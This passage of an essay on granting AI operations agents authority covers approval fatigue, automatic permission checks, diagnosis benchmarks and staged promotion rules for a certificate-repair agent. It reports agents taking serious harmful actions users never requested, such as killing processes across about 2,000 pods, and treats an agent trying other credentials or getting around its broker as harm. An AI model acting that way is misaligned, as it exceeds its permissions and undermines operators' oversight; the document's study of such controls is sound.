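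An engineer woken at night has no such picture and has to rely on the alert, so the laboratory result is probably the better guide to on-call work and to the certificate reminders that recipients ignored until the last week. It also suggests giving people a quick way to check an alert themselves, such as a link that shows the certificate the server is currently presenting.

### More automation, worse recovery

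Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) found quantitative support for Bainbridge's argument by combining the results of 18 experiments. As automation took over more of a task, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall. But when the automation failed, people who had relied on more of it performed worse and knew less about the state of the system.

The harm was most likely where automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. Operators usually worry about a different boundary, the one between proposing a repair and carrying it out. An agent with read-only access that collects logs and charts is less likely to cause this harm. If it also recommends a restart, it has chosen an action, and the engineer may stop working out what is wrong even though the restart still needs approval.

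Most of these experiments used simulated control tasks with ordinary automation, so they don't show how large the effect would be with a language model. An agent that explains its recommendation fluently might strengthen the effect, but it might also leave the engineer better informed if the explanation is correct and the engineer reads it.

### Sound reasons to refuse

Some refusals are good engineering. Each of the objections below names a problem that the operator can fix or at least measure.

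A renewal client that proves control of a domain through DNS needs permission to change DNS records. If the client's password covers the whole domain, an attacker who steals it can redirect the domain's website and email, so operators are right to be reluctant to put it on fifty servers. They can reduce this risk by pointing the one record the CA checks to a separate zone and giving the client a password for that zone only.

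Some older appliances cannot run a renewal client and accept a certificate only through a web page. The operator can put a modern server in front of such a device to handle secure connections, or replace the device. Both options cost money, so renewing by hand may be the sensible choice for a device due to retire next year.

Many companies require a person to approve every change to production. If a company has 1,000 certificates that last 47 days and renews each one about every 31 days, it needs about 11,650 approvals a year, which take about 970 hours at five minutes each. A standing approval for renewals that pass an outside check would serve the rule's purpose better than thousands of identical forms. But until the rule is changed, an engineer who ignores it takes a personal risk.

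Operators may resist automation when it is unclear who will be blamed for a failure. In DigiCert's survey, 57% of organisations classed certificate outages as infrastructure problems and 17% as security incidents (Pogorelec, 2026, *Certificate failures can cost firms over $250,000*). If the infrastructure and security teams disagree about who owns a failure, neither has much reason to volunteer for the automation. Agents make the problem worse. Amazon attributed the Cost Explorer outage to user error, and an engineer who reads that may well prefer to make changes by hand than answer for an agent's choices. Before an agent starts work, it helps to name the person who sets its permissions and is responsible for them.

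Few published tests of operations agents come from production, and engineering managers' reports are not encouraging either. The debugging company Undo surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies in July and August 2026. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 93% said an AI hallucination had led to an issue's root cause being misdiagnosed, and 81% had had a production incident linked to AI coding tools within six months. However, Undo sells tools for finding such faults, and the figures count companies with at least one case, not how often the tools are wrong. The findings justify a trial, perhaps a cautious one, but not a permanent refusal to use agents.

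### Habit and fear of losing work

One way to tell these objections from habit is to ask what would have to change for the person to agree. Someone worried about the DNS password can say that one with narrower permissions would be enough. If they get it and then keep raising new objections, the real reason is probably something else.

Fear of losing work can be entirely rational, but it isn't evidence about whether the automation is safe. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, recalls that Amazon's chief executive told staff in June 2025 that the company would need fewer of them because of AI. Amazon then cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October and another 16,000 in January, though the chief executive attributed the October cuts to culture. Cawley (2026), in *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout*, reports that developers increasingly distrust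 how AI may affect their jobs. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 33% of those who answered a question about their work were unhappy at work and 22% were happy, although AI is only one possible reason.

Better reliability figures will not ease operators' fear of losing their jobs, since a more reliable agent is a bigger threat to those jobs. Managers can ease part of this fear by deciding beforehand what staff will do with the time saved, including necessary work such as takeover drills and maintaining the outside checks. If managers intend to cut jobs, they should not expect the people affected to hand over everything they know about the system.

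### What engineers report and what they do

Developers use AI tools more than their stated trust would suggest. The Decoder reports that in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of nearly 50,000 developers, 84% used or planned to use AI tools, but 46% did not trust their accuracy and only 3% highly trusted their output. Stack Overflow (2026) found that daily use of AI agents at work had risen from 14% in the 2025 survey to 37% in a smaller poll in April 2026.

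Another survey suggests that distrust is falling. DORA, a Google research programme on software delivery, found that 90% of respondents used AI at work in 2025 and 30% had little or no trust in the code it wrote, according to Google Cloud. TechTarget gives the previous year's figure for distrust as 39.2%. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so they don't establish whether trust is rising or falling.

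Neither survey shows how carefully people check an agent's work. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked about this more directly in *Let the Agent Do It?*. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests.

| What respondents said about permission requests | Share |
|---|---|
| They read them carefully | 47.7% |
| They skim them | 33.6% |
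| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| They approve by default | 20.6% |
| They check writing, deletion or extra privileges more closely | 76.6% |
| They would never grant full administrator access | 56.1% |

Most respondents therefore distinguish between harmless and dangerous requests, which is the kind of specific trust Lee and See recommended. But they may misjudge which kind a request is. Of the 115 respondents, 73% believed they fully understood what their agent did, but almost half of the interviewees admitted that they understood it only partly or not at all. Salerno and colleagues warn that people usually overrate their own understanding, and the figures on carefulness are also self-reported.

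### Amazon's retail outages of March 2026

The Amazon engineer who followed an AI tool's advice from an outdated wiki was involved in one of several outages at the company's online shop. In early March 2026, the site had four severe incidents in a week. The longest lasted about six hours and prevented shoppers from checking out or seeing account information and prices. Amazon reviewed the incidents at a regular operations meeting the following Tuesday.

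The role of AI is disputed. Roytburg summarises reports by the Financial Times and CNBC, which had seen internal documents. An early draft of a briefing for the meeting listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of the previous year, but somebody removed that line beforehand. Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge, wrote that the company had not fully established safeguards for generative AI, and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the shop.

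Amazon replied that only the wiki incident involved AI tools, and that none of the incidents involved code written by AI. It said the cause of the wiki incident was unrelated to AI, because its systems had let a user error spread too far. It also denied introducing new approval rules for engineers who use AI, and noted that the Financial Times had corrected some of its first report. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* describes a broader tightening of rules, which could be consistent with that denial if the rules applied to every engineer.

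The disagreement is partly about wording. An engineer who follows an AI tool's advice makes an AI-assisted change without using AI-written code, so Amazon's denial about AI-written code and the draft briefing's reference to AI-assisted changes can both be accurate. But the accounts conflict on how many incidents involved AI, and outsiders cannot determine which is right.

Even if Amazon's account is accurate, it seems wrong to call the cause unrelated to AI. An engineer who opened the old wiki page might have seen its date, or noticed that it named a system the company had since replaced. A tool that turns the page into direct advice removes those warning signs. The tool should show which page it used and when that page was last edited, and state which parts of its advice are inference. Amazon is right that following the advice should not have been able to cause so much damage.

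### Why approval becomes a formality

"Controlled friction" usually means requiring more approvals, and the best current evidence on approvals comes from coding agents. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests to run a command or use a tool, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone is little evidence that users approve carelessly, since most requests are harmless.

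Anthropic therefore had a research company test whether people notice harmful permission requests. It hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command that could not run.

The testers rejected 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An automatic check by a separate model blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that the check missed. If a person had reviewed everything the check let through, the combined catch rate would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

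Anthropic was arguing for making the automatic check its default. The testers had no systems of their own at stake, and people guarding their own production database would presumably do better. The comparison also counts only dangerous commands, so it does not measure how often the check blocks safe ones. But low stakes do not easily explain the decline within a session, because the stakes did not change.

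The same decline happens more slowly in reviews of agents' code. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to public projects in 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on the code fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects went down over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

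The agents' code may have improved, which would justify approving more of it. Yu and colleagues did not measure quality directly and say they cannot rule this out. They favour habituation, the fading of attention with repetition, as the explanation because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. This pattern is some evidence of habituation, but better code would also need fewer comments.

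The most basic reason reviewers slip into routine approval is that harmful requests are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search for tools in images like those from a baggage scanner. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Harmful requests from an agent are probably rarer than one in a hundred.

Careful reading also takes a lot of time. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and a proper review takes 30 seconds, a reviewer spends more than eight hours reading requests for every harmful one. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees complained of having to click something "every 10 seconds", which defeats the purpose of a fast tool.

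If one request in 1,000 is harmful and reviewers catch 13.6% of those, they stop one harmful request for about every 7,350 requests they review. Under the earlier rule, a one-minute wait for each approval then saves time only if a harmful request would cause more than five days of outage. At the 5% catch rate of a tired reviewer, the outage would have to last about two weeks.

People respond to strict approval rules by approving in bulk. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code's users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. A strict approval rule can therefore result in less control than a milder one.

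### Watching instead of approving

Some of what looks like too much trust may be a sensible change in how operators supervise agents. New users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that they have moved from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when needed.

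That reading is reasonable, but interruptions are an imperfect sign of vigilance. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came from users who found the agent slow or excessive. Someone watching the agent also can't react in time to stop a production command that finishes in seconds, as at PocketOS. Reviewing the finished code doesn't solve this, because an agent's actions along the way may leave no trace in it, as *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out.

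### Fewer and weightier approvals

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its individual permission requests, so they evidently do read when the decision is substantial. They probably reject many of those plans because they prefer another approach, not because they have spotted a danger, so the gap doesn't measure safety. Still, a reviewer who is thinking about the plan may at least notice that it deletes something.

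If people approve fewer actions, something else has to screen the rest, and an automatic check is one option. Inside Anthropic, such a check stopped an agent from killing processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and from deleting training jobs on hundreds of processors. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval included a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users chose their own mode, so differences between the two groups of users could explain part of the gap.

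In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. Some were asked to approve each action, some were asked only about the ten that a model passed on to them, which included all seven oversteps, and some set four standing rules in advance. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary, the standing rules blocked less overreach than either alternative, and people explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions when asked.

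So cutting the number of requests helps only if people can recognise a bad one. The typed actions and pre-approved repairs described earlier can remove most requests. Specialists should write those rules once for the whole team, since individual users seem to write weak ones. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production. That advice is hard to reconcile with a 13.6% catch rate, unless people who get two such requests a week and have time to read them do much better than a tester facing the fiftieth prompt of the day. They probably do, but Anthropic's experiment did not test this.

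### Evidence before the recommendation

An approval request that opens with "restart the database (recommended)" encourages the reviewer to agree. The screen could instead show the dry run results first and show the agent's recommendation only after the reviewer has recorded a judgement.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested ways of presenting an AI system's suggestions to 199 participants, who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Participants relied less on wrong suggestions when they had to decide first, wait for the suggestion or ask for it than when they were simply shown the suggestion with an explanation. They disliked the designs that reduced this reliance the most.

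The dislike matters because engineers find ways around controls that annoy them. It seems best to reserve this procedure for irreversible or service-wide changes, where an extra two minutes is easy to justify. The evidence should also come from the broker, because if the agent chooses which facts to show, a wrong diagnosis will affect both the evidence and the recommendation.

### Planted test cases

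Anthropic's experiment suggests a test that any operator could run. The broker would occasionally send a reviewer a harmful request that it has blocked from running, and record the answer. Airport security services already do something similar by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage.

Planting ten harmful requests a month would be enough to tell good reviewers from bad ones. Reviewers who catch 90% of harmful requests have a 93% chance of stopping at least eight of the ten. Reviewers who catch 13.6% would almost never stop that many, and have a 23% chance of missing all ten. Ten requests are too few to distinguish an 80% catch rate from a 90% one, but most teams don't need that precision.

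Planted cases also make harmful requests more common, and Wolfe and colleagues' results suggest that this should improve attention. The team should know that the tests happen but not when, and the broker should reveal each test as soon as the reviewer answers. No tests should arrive during a real outage. Managers should use the results to improve the screen and adjust the number of requests, because if they use them to punish individuals, reviewers will protect themselves by rejecting everything.

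Yu and colleagues suggest the easier measure of flagging reviewers with long runs of approvals. The threshold must be high, because someone who correctly approves 97% of requests still has about a 5% chance of approving any given 100 in a row. Their other proposals include rotating reviewers, which should slow habituation but may send requests to people who know the service less well.

### Published failure rates

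An operator can also publish the agent's failure rate for each type of action beside the rate for people doing the same work. Suppose the agent made matters worse in 8 of 400 restarts and engineers did so in 4 of 100. The agent's 2% looks alarming on its own, but it is half the engineers' 4%. If the agent has also changed 12 DNS records without a failure, the operator should publish the number of changes too, because even an agent that fails 22% of the time would have a one-in-twenty chance of making 12 changes without a failure.

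Figures like these should reduce over-trust in actions with a short record, but they may do less for under-trust. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiment, people who had seen the model outperform them still preferred their own forecasts. Their follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. An operations team could apply this by letting engineers choose the hours in which the agent may act, or lower the limit on how many servers it may restart. These adjustments take little effort, and they can only narrow what the agent does.

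## Testing an agent before giving it more authority

An operator can't publish failure rates for a new agent because it has no record. The agent has to build one by working, but in the most realistic tests its mistakes can hurt users. It makes sense to start with tests that cannot harm anyone and to add risk only after the agent passes them.

### Five tests in order of risk

Zhao and colleagues put the tests in the order below. The examples apply it to an agent that repairs failed certificate renewals.

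| Test | Example | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored data | The agent explains faults that researchers caused on purpose | Whether it finds known causes | How it copes with messier real faults |
| Replay of past incidents | It reads the records of last year's failed renewals | Whether it would have diagnosed the company's own faults | Whether its repairs would have worked |
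| Sandbox | It repairs faults planted in a copy of the system | Whether its repairs and rollbacks work there | Whether production behaves like the copy |
| Watching live incidents | It investigates new failures but cannot change anything | Whether it copes with current faults and missing data | What its repairs would have done |
| Narrow, reversible actions in production | It loads a new certificate on one of twenty servers | Whether it helps users, and what harm it does | Whether wider or different actions would be safe |

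Replaying old incidents is an easy test to get wrong, because the records often include measurements that engineers collected only once they suspected the cause, and sometimes a chat message that names it. The operator should give the agent only the records that existed when the alert fired. Replay also covers only incidents that somebody noticed and wrote up.

When the agent watches live incidents, engineers should record their own diagnosis before they see the agent's. Otherwise they may defer to it, and the test will overstate the agent's accuracy. The engineers fix the fault themselves, so the agent's proposed repair remains untested even if its diagnosis was right.

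Zhao and colleagues add that nobody should claim more about a system than its most demanding test supports. A high score on stored data is a reason to try the agent in a sandbox, but not to give it write access in production.

### How far published agents have got

By this standard, there is little evidence for agents that make changes. Of the 22 language-model systems that Zhao and colleagues audited, none acts with approval and only two act alone within limits. One, Nissist, carries out steps from troubleshooting guides and hands unsupported steps to an engineer. Its developers tested it in a study with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents. The other is STRATUS, the agent that undoes its failed repairs. Its results come from practice incidents.

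Twelve of the 22 systems have evidence from a deployment or a user study, mostly for advice and investigation. A deployment shows that people use a system, but not that incidents end sooner or do less harm.

The researchers searched academic databases and preprint collections up to August 2026 and followed citations from earlier surveys. They accepted preprints and industrial systems that were described in enough detail and excluded marketing claims. To be included in the audit, a system also had to have been tested on an operations task that revealed how much authority it had.

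The audit of 22 systems leaves out commercial products, private company systems, and some published work, including AOI, which made changes in its tests. Only one of the 22 publications is from 2026, so most of the results come from models well behind today's. The lack of systems that act with approval may be partly due to what the audit left out, since AWS sells an agent that works that way.

Even so, the general pattern is probably real. Bilal and colleagues' review of 185 records also found fairly strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, but much less for agents that change configurations.

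### What counts as a correct diagnosis

Diagnosis is worth testing separately from repair, but the score depends heavily on what the test accepts as a correct answer.

In *OpenRCA 2.0*, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built 500 test cases from faults that researchers had planted. Because they knew what had been broken, they could trace how each fault spread to the symptoms. They tested 11 leading models and scored the answers in three ways.

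| What the answer had to contain | Average success |
|---|---|
| At least one service that really was a cause | 76.0% |
| Such a service, with a correct path from it to the symptoms | 61.5% |
| The exact set of causes, with none missing or added | 20.7% |

An operator who wants the agent to make repairs should care more about the 20.7% than the 76.0%, which a vendor could truthfully advertise. If two faults together caused an outage and the agent repairs only one, users may still have no service. The gap between 76.0% and 61.5% also matters. In those cases the agent named a right service but didn't correctly explain how it caused the trouble, so it might restart the service when the remedy was to change a setting. These figures are averages over 11 models, so the best model probably did better.

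Another 2026 test, ORCA-bench, gives agents 1,079 on-call tasks on a live practice system, with access to its measurements and source code. Zhao and colleagues report that agents invented causes in up to 40% of cases, and that the availability of source code affected every measure of performance. The 40% is the highest rate, not the average, and all the tasks use the same practice system. Even so, the finding is a reason to require that each claim in a diagnosis link to its supporting record, so that separate software can check the link.

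Newer models do better, but their scores vary greatly from test to test. Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) tests models three times on the stored records of each of 59 incidents. The model must identify the smallest set of independent causes. It scores zero on an attempt if it misses any cause. Otherwise, its score is the share of its answers that are right, so one right cause and one wrong one score 50%. In May 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 47%. By late November, GPT-5.6 Sol led with 56.2%, ahead of Step 5 Preview (55.6%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (52.5%), according to Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*.

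More investigation did not always help. In the May results, GPT-5.5 averaged 31 steps per task and scored 46%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 steps and scored 30%. Artificial Analysis and IBM explain that models that investigate too long tend to list symptoms as causes. Operators should therefore limit how long an agent investigates and check whether extra steps improve its answer.

Some tests have become too easy to distinguish between the best models. Edge Delta, a monitoring vendor, built *RCA Bench* to test whether a model can find the code change behind an incident. GPT-6 Astra passed all 108 trials, and Gemini 4 Argon later matched it. Edge Delta's *Blast Radius Bench* tests whether a model can work out which service failed first and how the failure spread. GPT-6 Astra ranked first there too, but no model passed more than 65% of the trials. A model can therefore get a perfect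 score on one part of diagnosis and still be unreliable at another.

Published test scores are useful for choosing which models to try, but they are a poor basis for granting authority because a company's faults, tools and records will differ from those in the test. Testing the agent on fifty of the company's own past incidents, and scoring its answers against the complete set of causes for each, would be more informative.

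### Narya's experiments in production

Zhao and colleagues found controlled production results for only one system, Microsoft's Narya, which uses no language model. *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) describes how Narya predicts which of Azure's physical machines will fail and acts beforehand to protect customers' virtual machines running on them.

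Narya chooses from a fixed list of responses. It can stop placing new virtual machines on a suspect machine, move the existing ones elsewhere, restart the machine's main software, or do nothing. To find out which response works best for a type of fault, it randomly assigns suspect machines to several responses. It counts interruptions over the next 10 to 30 days, including those on the machines that received the moved virtual machines. Otherwise, a response could look successful when it had only moved the interruptions to other machines.

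Narya reduced interruptions from the hardware faults it targets by about 26% compared with the earlier fixed policy. Always choosing the best response would have reduced them by 35%. Narya had been running for 15 months, but the 26% is an estimate from nine experiments in March 2020. Monthly reductions mostly ranged from 20% to 40%.

Several of the experiments had results that the team did not expect:

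- After a few encouraging offline tests, the team tried the restart on machines with a disk controller error. All 51 attempts failed because the machines did not meet the conditions for it.
- In an earlier experiment on the same fault, moving the virtual machines away seemed no better than doing nothing at first. The benefit became clear only after several months.
- For a storage delay, doing nothing looked slightly better from January 2020, but from late March moving the work away was consistently better. The team did not know what had changed.

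These results are a good reason to run the last test in the table, since offline tests would probably have missed all three. Production evidence can take a long time to collect, however. The experiments that reached a clear answer took 12 to 140 days, with a median of about 30.

Experimenting on customers means that some of them receive the worse response. *Deoxys* (2024), which describes a later system for handling unhealthy machines, argues that methods like Narya's need a learning period in production, during which they can make service worse. Deoxys learns from stored records instead. This is safer in the short run, but the records may contain few examples of responses that were rarely chosen in the past.

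Narya reduces the harm by limiting how often it may use each response and how many machines it may take out of use. It also waits for a minimum number of results before changing how it chooses among responses. In simulations of the disk controller experiment without these safeguards, it settled on a single response in 27% of runs, and in 19% of those runs that response was the worst one.

The same method would suit an operations agent with a short list of reversible repairs. If engineers and the agent can both handle a type of fault safely, the operator can randomly assign each incident of that type to one or the other and compare recovery times and side effects. The method would not suit an agent that writes its own commands, because there would be too few examples of each command to compare. Microsoft's *Azure’s shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime* reports that Narya's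 successor, in use since 2024, has reduced reboots further, by more than 36%.

### Network repair at very large scale

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) is the most ambitious production report on language-model agents. Malik, who works in Microsoft's Azure networking group, describes agents that repair routers, switches, load balancers and firewalls for a major cloud provider. One agent classifies the incident, another plans the repair, a third carries it out and a fourth checks the result. The agents gain authority one category of incident at a time.

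Malik reports that, for well-understood faults, the agents resolved more than 90% of incidents without a person, and repairs took minutes instead of hours. Fewer than 5% of cases involved an unnecessary repair, and none of those affected customers. Malik also reports that there were no critical incidents and that every automatic rollback succeeded.

But the paper does not give the number of incidents or repairs, the exact length of the trial (only "multiple months"), or the share of all incidents that count as well understood. If that share is a fifth, a 90% success rate on well-understood incidents amounts to 18% of all incidents. The trial also had no randomly chosen comparison group, so the agents may have been faster partly because they received easier incidents.

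The paper's most important omission for judging safety is the number of repairs. Without it, readers cannot tell how much a record with no critical incidents shows. Such a record is weak evidence of safety after 300 repairs and quite strong evidence after 30,000.

### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose each action has a chance *p* of doing harm, and actions are independent. The chance of *n* actions in a row without harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A clean record rules out, at the usual 95% confidence level, any value of *p* that would have produced such a record less than 5% of the time. The highest value it leaves open satisfies

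(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The last column of the table applies it to 11,650 actions, the yearly number of renewals for 1,000 certificates that last 47 days.

| Runs without harm | Highest harm rate still plausible | Harmful actions a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | about 350 |
| 300 | 1% | about 116 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 12 |
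| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 1 |

The true rate may be far lower than these limits, or even zero. But after 300 clean runs, an operator still can't tell a very safe agent from one that would do harm twice a week. GPT-6 Astra's 108 passes out of 108 are consistent with a failure rate of nearly 3%, even on incidents just like those in the test.

Showing that fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs are harmful takes about 30,000 runs without a harmful one, or more than two and a half years at 11,650 runs a year. If one run is harmful, the test needs about 47,000 runs in total. The developer will probably have replaced the model several times before the test ends.

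The calculation also assumes that the operator notices every harmful action. If the checks catch only half of them, the plausible rate after 300 apparently clean runs rises from 1% to 2%.

Testing two safeguards separately takes far fewer runs than testing them together. Suppose the agent makes no harmful request in 300 tests, so it probably makes one less than 1% of the time. The operator then sends 300 harmful requests to the broker, which blocks them all, so it probably misses fewer than 1% of such requests. If the two safeguards fail independently, fewer than 1 in 10,000 actions would do harm, and showing this took 600 tests instead of 30,000.

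That estimate is too optimistic if one mistake can mislead both the agent and the broker. If both read a label that wrongly marks a production server as a test server, both will treat it as one. The harmful requests should therefore include some based on wrong labels, out-of-date records and mistakes the agent made in earlier tests.

### Rare and linked failures

Some faults appear only under unusual conditions. If an agent does harm only when a certificate authority is partly out of service, which happens in one run in 1,000, there is a 74% chance that 300 runs will not reveal the fault. Testers can find it faster by creating the condition in a sandbox than by adding ordinary runs. They can also create other conditions that have caused trouble before, such as a deleted DNS record or an expired password.

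Similar runs also provide less evidence than the same number of varied runs. A sandbox test might repeat each of 30 faults ten times. If the agent always does the same thing with the same fault, the operator has only 30 independent results, and the plausible failure rate is about 10% rather than 1%. The repeats still show whether the agent is consistent.

In production, a shared cause can produce many failures at once. In one of Narya's experiments, a single machine accounted for 106 interruptions in one day. When Narya flagged a machine again during an experiment, Levy and colleagues gave it the same response as before, because repeated results from one machine are not independent.

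A mass revocation would be the worst case for a certificate agent. A company might go a year without one, so even 11,650 clean renewals could provide no evidence of how the agent behaves when it must replace 1,000 certificates in a day. If it misunderstood the certificate authority's notice, it could make 1,000 wrong changes. The agent therefore needs a limit on changes per hour, however long its clean record is.

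### A promotion rule for certificate repair

Malik bases promotion on five measures: how often an agent resolves incidents correctly, how long it takes, how often it acts needlessly or wrongly, how often its changes have to be rolled back, and how often people override it. An agent has to stay above a threshold on all five for a minimum period, but the paper does not state the thresholds, so the rule is not usable as written.

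Consider a company that makes 11,650 renewals a year, of which 2% fail and need more than an automatic retry. That comes to about 233 repairs a year, or 58 a quarter. Before the trial starts, the operator limits what the agent may ever do alone:

- It may rerun a renewal, obtain a certificate, and load it on one server at a time, with an outside check after each.
- It may act only while the old certificate has at least seven days left, so that people have time to step in.
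- It may not change DNS records, revoke a certificate or remove a name from one without approval.
- It may repair at most five certificates an hour.

The agent then has to pass each stage in turn. The thresholds are judgements, and a larger company could reasonably ask for more evidence.

| Stage | Minimum evidence | Conditions for promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | 60 past failures | It finds the complete cause in 90% and cites a record for each claim |
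| Sandbox | 300 runs covering at least 100 different faults | It repairs 95%, every rollback works, and it does no harm |
| Watching live failures | Three months and 50 failures | It matches the engineers' final diagnosis in 90% and proposes nothing harmful |
| Acting with approval | Six months and 100 repairs | 95% succeed, engineers reject or alter at most 5%, and it does no harm |

A repair succeeds if the outside check finds the new certificate on every server and it is still there a day later. The agent causes harm if it makes a server stop accepting connections or present an invalid certificate, even for a minute. Any attempt to use another credential or get around the broker also counts as harm, even if it fails.

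The agent should be free to pass difficult cases to a person, but the operator has to count them. Otherwise an agent could reach 95% by attempting only the easy ones. Attempting 70% of the failures its permissions cover is a reasonable minimum. Some replay and sandbox cases should have too little evidence for a diagnosis, so that passing them to a person is the right answer.

Malik's measure of speed matters less here. A 47-day certificate leaves about 16 days for a repair, so an agent that takes an hour is as useful as one that takes a minute.

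Even after 100 repairs without harm, the rate of harm could plausibly be as high as 3%, or about seven harmful repairs a year. That is acceptable for this task only because each mistake affects one server, the old certificate is still valid, and the outside check would find the fault quickly. The same record would not justify letting an agent delete databases or make DNS changes. DNS changes would need their own trial.

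### Demotion and retesting

Promotion should be easy to reverse. Malik demotes an agent automatically for one category of incident if it fails too often there, and returns the whole system to giving advice if failures rise everywhere. For certificate repair, the broker could apply these rules:

- After any harmful action, the agent becomes read-only until a person has found the cause and added the case to the sandbox tests.
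- After three failed repairs in the last ten, it needs approval again.
- If engineers reverse or redo more than 10% of its repairs in a month, it needs approval until someone has reviewed them.
- If the outside check stops reporting, the agent makes no changes until it returns.

The limit of three failures in ten is a compromise. An agent with a true failure rate of 5% would reach it in only about 1% of batches of ten, while one whose failure rate had risen to 30% would reach it in 62%. A limit of two would catch the worse agent sooner, but it would also demote the better one in about 9% of batches, or roughly twice a year.

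The operator also has to retest the agent whenever something important changes, such as its model, instructions, tools, permissions or the data it reads. Changes to the data are easy to overlook. Levy and colleagues had to repair Narya after another team altered the format of some important signals. Zhao and colleagues warn that an agent's tools can change even when the model keeps the same name, and recommend recording the version of each part in every test.

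After a new model arrives, the agent should repeat the replay and sandbox tests, which might take a day or two, before it makes any change. It should then need approval for its next 20 live repairs, or about a month's work at this company. Restarting the nine months of live trials would be more cautious, but if models change every few months, the agent would never finish them. The shorter retest is defensible because the limits on the agent's actions stay the same. If the operator also widens those limits, the newly allowed actions should go through every stage.

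If an operator changes models four times a year, the agent would still work with approval for about four months a year. The operator may do better to keep one version for six months or more, if the vendor allows it, and to skip upgrades that do not improve certificate repair. If the vendor can replace the model without notice, the broker should check the version before each repair and refuse changes from any version that has not passed testing.

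The tests also need maintenance. If engineers adjust the agent's instructions until it passes a fixed set of cases, its score will rise faster than its ability. The operator should hide about a fifth of the cases from these engineers and regularly replace the hidden cases with recent failures.
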